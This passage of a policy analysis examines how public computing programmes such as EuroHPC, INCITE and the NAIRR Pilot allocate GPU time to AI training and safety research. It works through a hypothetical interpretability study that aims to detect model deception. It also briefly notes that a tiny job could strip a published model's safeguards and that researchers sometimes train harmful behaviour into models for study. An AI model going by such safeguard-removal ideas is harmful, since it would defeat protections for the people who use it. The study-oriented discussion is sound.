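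These steps involve people and time, so they can't be compared directly with the 6% of research compute that Anthropic measured in July. The delay could raise that share considerably. If the postponed run would have used a fifth of the research machines, those GPUs would be free for six weeks, and Anthropic could give them to safety teams, other researchers or customers. Repeating the July measurement in December would show which it chose.

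## Whether the criteria of scientific computing fit AI work

An AI company can change how it divides compute whenever its managers choose. Public programmes have to follow published criteria, and they developed most of these for simulations in fields such as physics and climate science. The argument for using the same criteria for AI has four premises:

1. The scarce resource is the same.
2. A written plan lets reviewers foresee the work.
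3. Efficient use of the machine indicates good use.
4. The results appear in publications.

If all four premises are true, a panel that can choose between climate simulations should also be able to choose between AI projects. They hold fairly well for large training runs but much less well for safety research.

### Testing the premises

Like a large simulation, a large training run needs many processors at once on a fast network, often for weeks. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) describes supercomputers as ideally suited, in principle, to long jobs such as training language models.

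Safety researchers often need something other than a large block of GPU time. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises an NSF-funded meeting of AI researchers and computing specialists. It reports that few AI researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many will need interactive access to four to eight. Others mainly lack access to a model's parameters, which extra GPUs can't provide. Hardware is also less interchangeable than a list of GPU-hours suggests, because moving a trained model to a different type of processor is hard in practice. This is a problem if a programme such as the NAIRR Pilot assigns a team to a different machine from the one it requested.

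A written plan works well for a large training run. Once a team has fixed the number of parameters and training tokens, reviewers can calculate the computing hours needed and use small runs to help predict the loss, though training doesn't always converge on a usable model. Safety research is harder to plan because one result often determines the next experiment. Gil and Jha write that, across AI, the projects that need more resources tend to be highly exploratory, with methods that are immature by design. These projects are at a disadvantage when a proposal has to state what the team will do and what it expects to find.

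Efficiency also matters more for training than for safety research. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, doubling a program's speed on the same GPUs saves $2.5 million on a training run of two million GPU-hours, but only $2,500 on a safety study of 2,000 GPU-hours, which may be less than the cost of an engineer's time. Many AI projects need only one server and, according to Gil and Jha, might not keep it fully busy.

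Publications are an incomplete record of AI training and safety research. The main result of a training run may be the model itself, so requiring researchers to publish its parameters can be more useful than requiring a paper. In safety research, a good result may be too dangerous to publish in full. Academics who take part-time jobs at companies to get compute often can't publish what they do there, so a strong researcher may have few publications.

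Counting papers would also favour quick projects. Gil and Jha describe a conference system with frequent deadlines that encourages many small studies, each leading to an eight-page paper.

### Approving a laboratory instead of a project

Gil and Jha suggest approving compute for something larger than a single project, such as a research theme or all of a laboratory's work over a certain period. University clusters often do this already, letting a laboratory keep its share for as long as the machines last. The workshop also recommended that programmes accept proposals with "under-defined experiment descriptions and outcomes" and let teams redirect their experiments as they learn.

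Approving a series of studies together could save a lot of time. Suppose a laboratory runs six two-month studies, each dependent on the one before. If every study needs its own three-month approval, the series takes 30 months, compared with 15 months if a single approval at the start covers them all.

These recommendations record what the participants agreed on, and many of the participants would benefit from easier access to compute. There is also a good case for reviewing projects one by one.

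The first reason is accountability. With a project award, a programme can compare the final report with the proposal. If a laboratory promised only "research on interpretability", almost any work on the subject would fulfil that promise.

Project review is also fairer to outsiders. A newcomer can submit an excellent plan, but a reviewer judging a whole laboratory will rely more on its reputation. Gil and Jha themselves describe uneven access, particularly for universities with only one or two AI academics or little computing of their own. Long awards could make this worse. If a programme with 10 million GPU-hours a year commits 8 million a year to established laboratories for three years, applicants in the second and third years have to compete for the remaining 2 million.

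A plan also helps reviewers prevent waste. They can question a request such as the one for 18,000 node-hours only because the team has to say what it will run.

A programme could combine the two approaches. For example, it could give a laboratory 50,000 GPU-hours for a year, let it run any experiment of up to 2,500 GPU-hours without asking, and require a one-page plan for anything larger. It could also reserve part of the machine for single projects, so that newcomers always have something to apply for.

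### Supercomputers and cloud services

Some of the mismatch comes from how supercomputers work. Garcia Lopez and colleagues write that a supercomputer user reserves a fixed set of servers, sets up the software and waits in a queue for minutes to days. A commercial cloud user shares hardware with others and can add or release capacity as needed, but usually gets a slower network and loses some performance to the software that divides up the machines.

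Training suits supercomputers because it is a long job with fixed needs. Many safety tests consist mostly of running a finished model, which comes in bursts and suits the cloud better.

Supercomputing panels ask detailed questions about a team's program partly because the team has to manage the hardware itself. Garcia Lopez and colleagues warn that users who don't know how to do this may reserve too much, or run programs that can't use several processors at once. If the system chose suitable hardware automatically, reviewers could ask small teams fewer technical questions. Those teams would still need a usage limit, because a faulty program that keeps 200 GPUs running over a 60-hour weekend uses 12,000 GPU-hours.

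Garcia Lopez and colleagues propose giving each public AI centre both systems and letting either system use the other's idle GPUs. A programme would then not have to decide months ahead how many GPUs to set aside for short experiments. Technical problems remain, including how to share data and keep users' work separate.

### What EuroHPC changed for AI

EuroHPC JU created separate access modes for AI instead of adapting its existing ones. According to its *AI Factories*, these modes give priority to start-ups and other small companies, with fast access and "minimal administrative overhead". Researchers use the AI for Science mode, where decisions come sooner than for Regular access and awards last half as long.

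Much of the time is saved because the experts don't meet or rank the proposals. Selections for the largest projects need higher-level approval. For example, EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a Governing Board decision on an Extreme Scale round, published in November 2026. Companies with certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, pass automatically without expert evaluation and get priority, according to EuroHPC JU.

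EuroHPC JU gave AI researchers a faster procedure, but for scientific proposals it kept the technical check, the three scoring criteria and the final report. This suits a training run that a team can plan in advance better than it suits exploratory work, especially if the hours are fixed. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), a team couldn't change its total hours after the award, so it had to apply again if it needed a larger experiment after seeing its first results.

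The available figures say more about awards than about demand. In a presentation from November 2024, EuroHPC JU gave these totals, from which the averages follow:

| Access mode | Projects | Node-hours | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 138,000 |
| AI and Data-Intensive Applications | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |

The AI mode was new that year and had enough compute for 27 awards at each cut-off. Three cut-offs should have produced decisions by then, so about 81 awards were possible. Either few teams applied or many failed the review, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of applications.

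Demand has probably grown since. EuroHPC JU warns in its current AI for Science call that high demand may make some machines unavailable. AI projects can also now use a much larger share of EuroHPC's access time, up to 25% for science and up to 30% for industry.

Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counts 145 million node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects, but doesn't separate AI from other work. Some of the largest AI awards came through a competition instead of the normal access modes. EuroHPC JU (2025) reports that four start-ups won a total of 8 million GPU-hours. At four GPUs per node, that is twice what the AI mode's first 25 projects received. None of these figures measures what the recipients achieved.

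### One interpretability request

Suppose a team studying how to detect deception wants to find which of a model's internal calculations change when it gives a false answer. The team downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and plans 6,000 jobs. Each job takes half an hour on one node, a server with four H100s, so the study needs 3,000 node-hours, or 12,000 GPU-hours, worth $30,000.

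The team has timed its program, which reaches only 8% of peak speed because it keeps stopping to save the model's calculations. The team can describe the first 1,500 jobs in detail, but the other 4,500 depend on the results of those jobs. The table applies tests from supercomputing programmes first, then those from safety funders.

| Test | Result | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs use about 20% of a leading supercomputer | Fails, because each job uses one server | Only for choosing the machine |
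| The program scales to many servers | Passes easily, because the jobs are independent | Little, since a bad study would pass too |
| The program uses each server efficiently | Fails, at 8% of peak | Somewhat, because a faster program would save hours |
| The plan lists all the runs | Fails, with 4,500 jobs undecided | No, if the team sets a limit and stopping points |
| The hours follow from measurements | Passes | Yes |
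| The work is relevant to safety | Passes | Yes |
| The test measures what the team claims | Fails | Yes, because the results could be misleading |
| Someone could use the result | Uncertain, because it may not apply to other models | Yes, though a second model could help answer this |

The team would fail the 20% test and be turned away from INCITE, which is reasonable as long as a smaller machine is available. Reviewers should ask about the low efficiency. If the program could process several prompts together and run twice as fast, the team would save 6,000 GPU-hours, or $15,000. That saving would justify a few days of an engineer's time, but the low efficiency isn't a good reason to reject the study.

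A technical assessment would miss the serious problem, which is construct validity: the detector may not measure deception. A model can also give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one, so the team may end up detecting ignorance instead. The team should first check that the model answers the same questions correctly when it has no reason to deceive, which would take only a small part of the allocation.

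EuroHPC's AI for Science mode would also be a poor fit, because its smallest awards in autumn 2025 were 20,000 node-hours, nearly seven times what this team needs. Development access offers a more suitable amount, but EuroHPC JU created it for writing and improving code.

A queue could also slow the work more than a shortage of GPUs would. Suppose the team divides its jobs into 20 rounds of 300, each depending on the last. With 50 servers, each round takes three hours, so all 20 take 60 hours. If each round first waits a day in the queue, the queue adds 20 days. A wait of a few hours would do little harm, because the researchers need time to read the results anyway.

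### Danger from the trained model

A simulation usually produces data, whereas a training run produces a model that other people may be able to copy and use. Few supercomputing criteria deal with this directly. EuroHPC's 2024 AI call made applicants promise not to use their results for military purposes.

The EU also plans AI Gigafactories, sites with at least 75,000 processors as powerful as an H100. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes preliminary plans to limit access to users from like-minded countries, screen those users for security risks and require extra protection for critical applications. Gil and Jha want access to national machines to depend on responsible research practices, including attention to safety and privacy.

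These rules mainly concern who the users are, what they intend and how they work. A well-meaning team from an approved country could satisfy them and still train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The number of GPU-hours requested is a poor guide to danger. A job as small as the NAIRR Pilot's 4.4 GPU-hour example might be enough to remove a published model's safeguards. A programme could require a safety case for its largest training runs, but every applicant who plans to train or adapt a model should answer a short question about what the result could do that public models can't, and who will have access to it.

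Reviewers shouldn't automatically reject a request because the work is dangerous, since safety researchers sometimes train a harmful behaviour into a model to study it. Reviewers need to know how the team will contain the model and whether the team will delete the parameters afterwards.

### Urgency and openness

INCITE applicants wait about five months for a decision, which is too long for a team that wants to test a newly released model before its developer replaces it. Supercomputing has precedents for work that needs an immediate response, such as the earthquake prediction and wildfire modelling that Garcia Lopez and colleagues mention. A programme could reserve a little capacity for urgent safety tests and run interruptible jobs on it the rest of the time. On a machine with 1,000 GPUs, a 3% reserve would supply about 5,000 GPU-hours a week.

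The programme would need a strict definition of urgency, since most applicants would like to go first. It could ask each applicant for the date after which the result would lose most of its value, and the reason.

Gil and Jha also want programmes to allow for the rush before conference deadlines, which is harder to justify as a priority. Many teams share the same deadline, so if they all move to the front of the queue, they still have to wait for one another. Missing a conference can also hurt a researcher's career without making much difference to the public.

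Most public programmes favour open results, and the NAIRR Pilot requires them. In AI, a paper alone may not be enough for others to reproduce a result. Gil and Jha point out that many large-scale findings are difficult or impossible to reproduce because other researchers lack the original data, software or machines. A programme could also ask teams to publish their code and settings.

Full openness can conflict with safety, and a team that publishes the parameters of a dangerous model can't take them back. A programme could make publication the default but let a team ask to delay it or to leave out specific details. Someone other than the team should decide, because otherwise the team could use the exception to hide disappointing results.

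### Checking that teams do what they said

A supercomputing centre can easily record how many hours a team uses, but confirming what the team used them for is much harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying use and allocating compute fairly between users among the unsolved technical problems of public computing.

One possible approach is workload classification, or inferring what kind of job is running from how it uses the machine. The interpretability study should use one server at a time, with low efficiency and little traffic between servers. If the team secretly trained a large model on 50 servers, the difference would be obvious, but running a commercial chatbot on the same servers might look much like the approved work.

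Reading the prompts and answers would answer the question but might expose medical records or unpublished ideas. Reuel and colleagues want any checks to protect the privacy of users and of the people whose data those users study.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of those but flags 5% of the legitimate jobs. It will flag 95 violations and 495 legitimate jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. A programme should therefore respond to an alarm by asking the team for an explanation, and suspend access only if it finds better evidence.

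Approving a whole laboratory or research theme makes these checks harder, because "interpretability research" could describe almost any job that runs an open-weight model. A programme that approves compute this broadly should ask teams to keep a brief log of what each group of jobs was for, then compare a sample of the entries with the machine's records.
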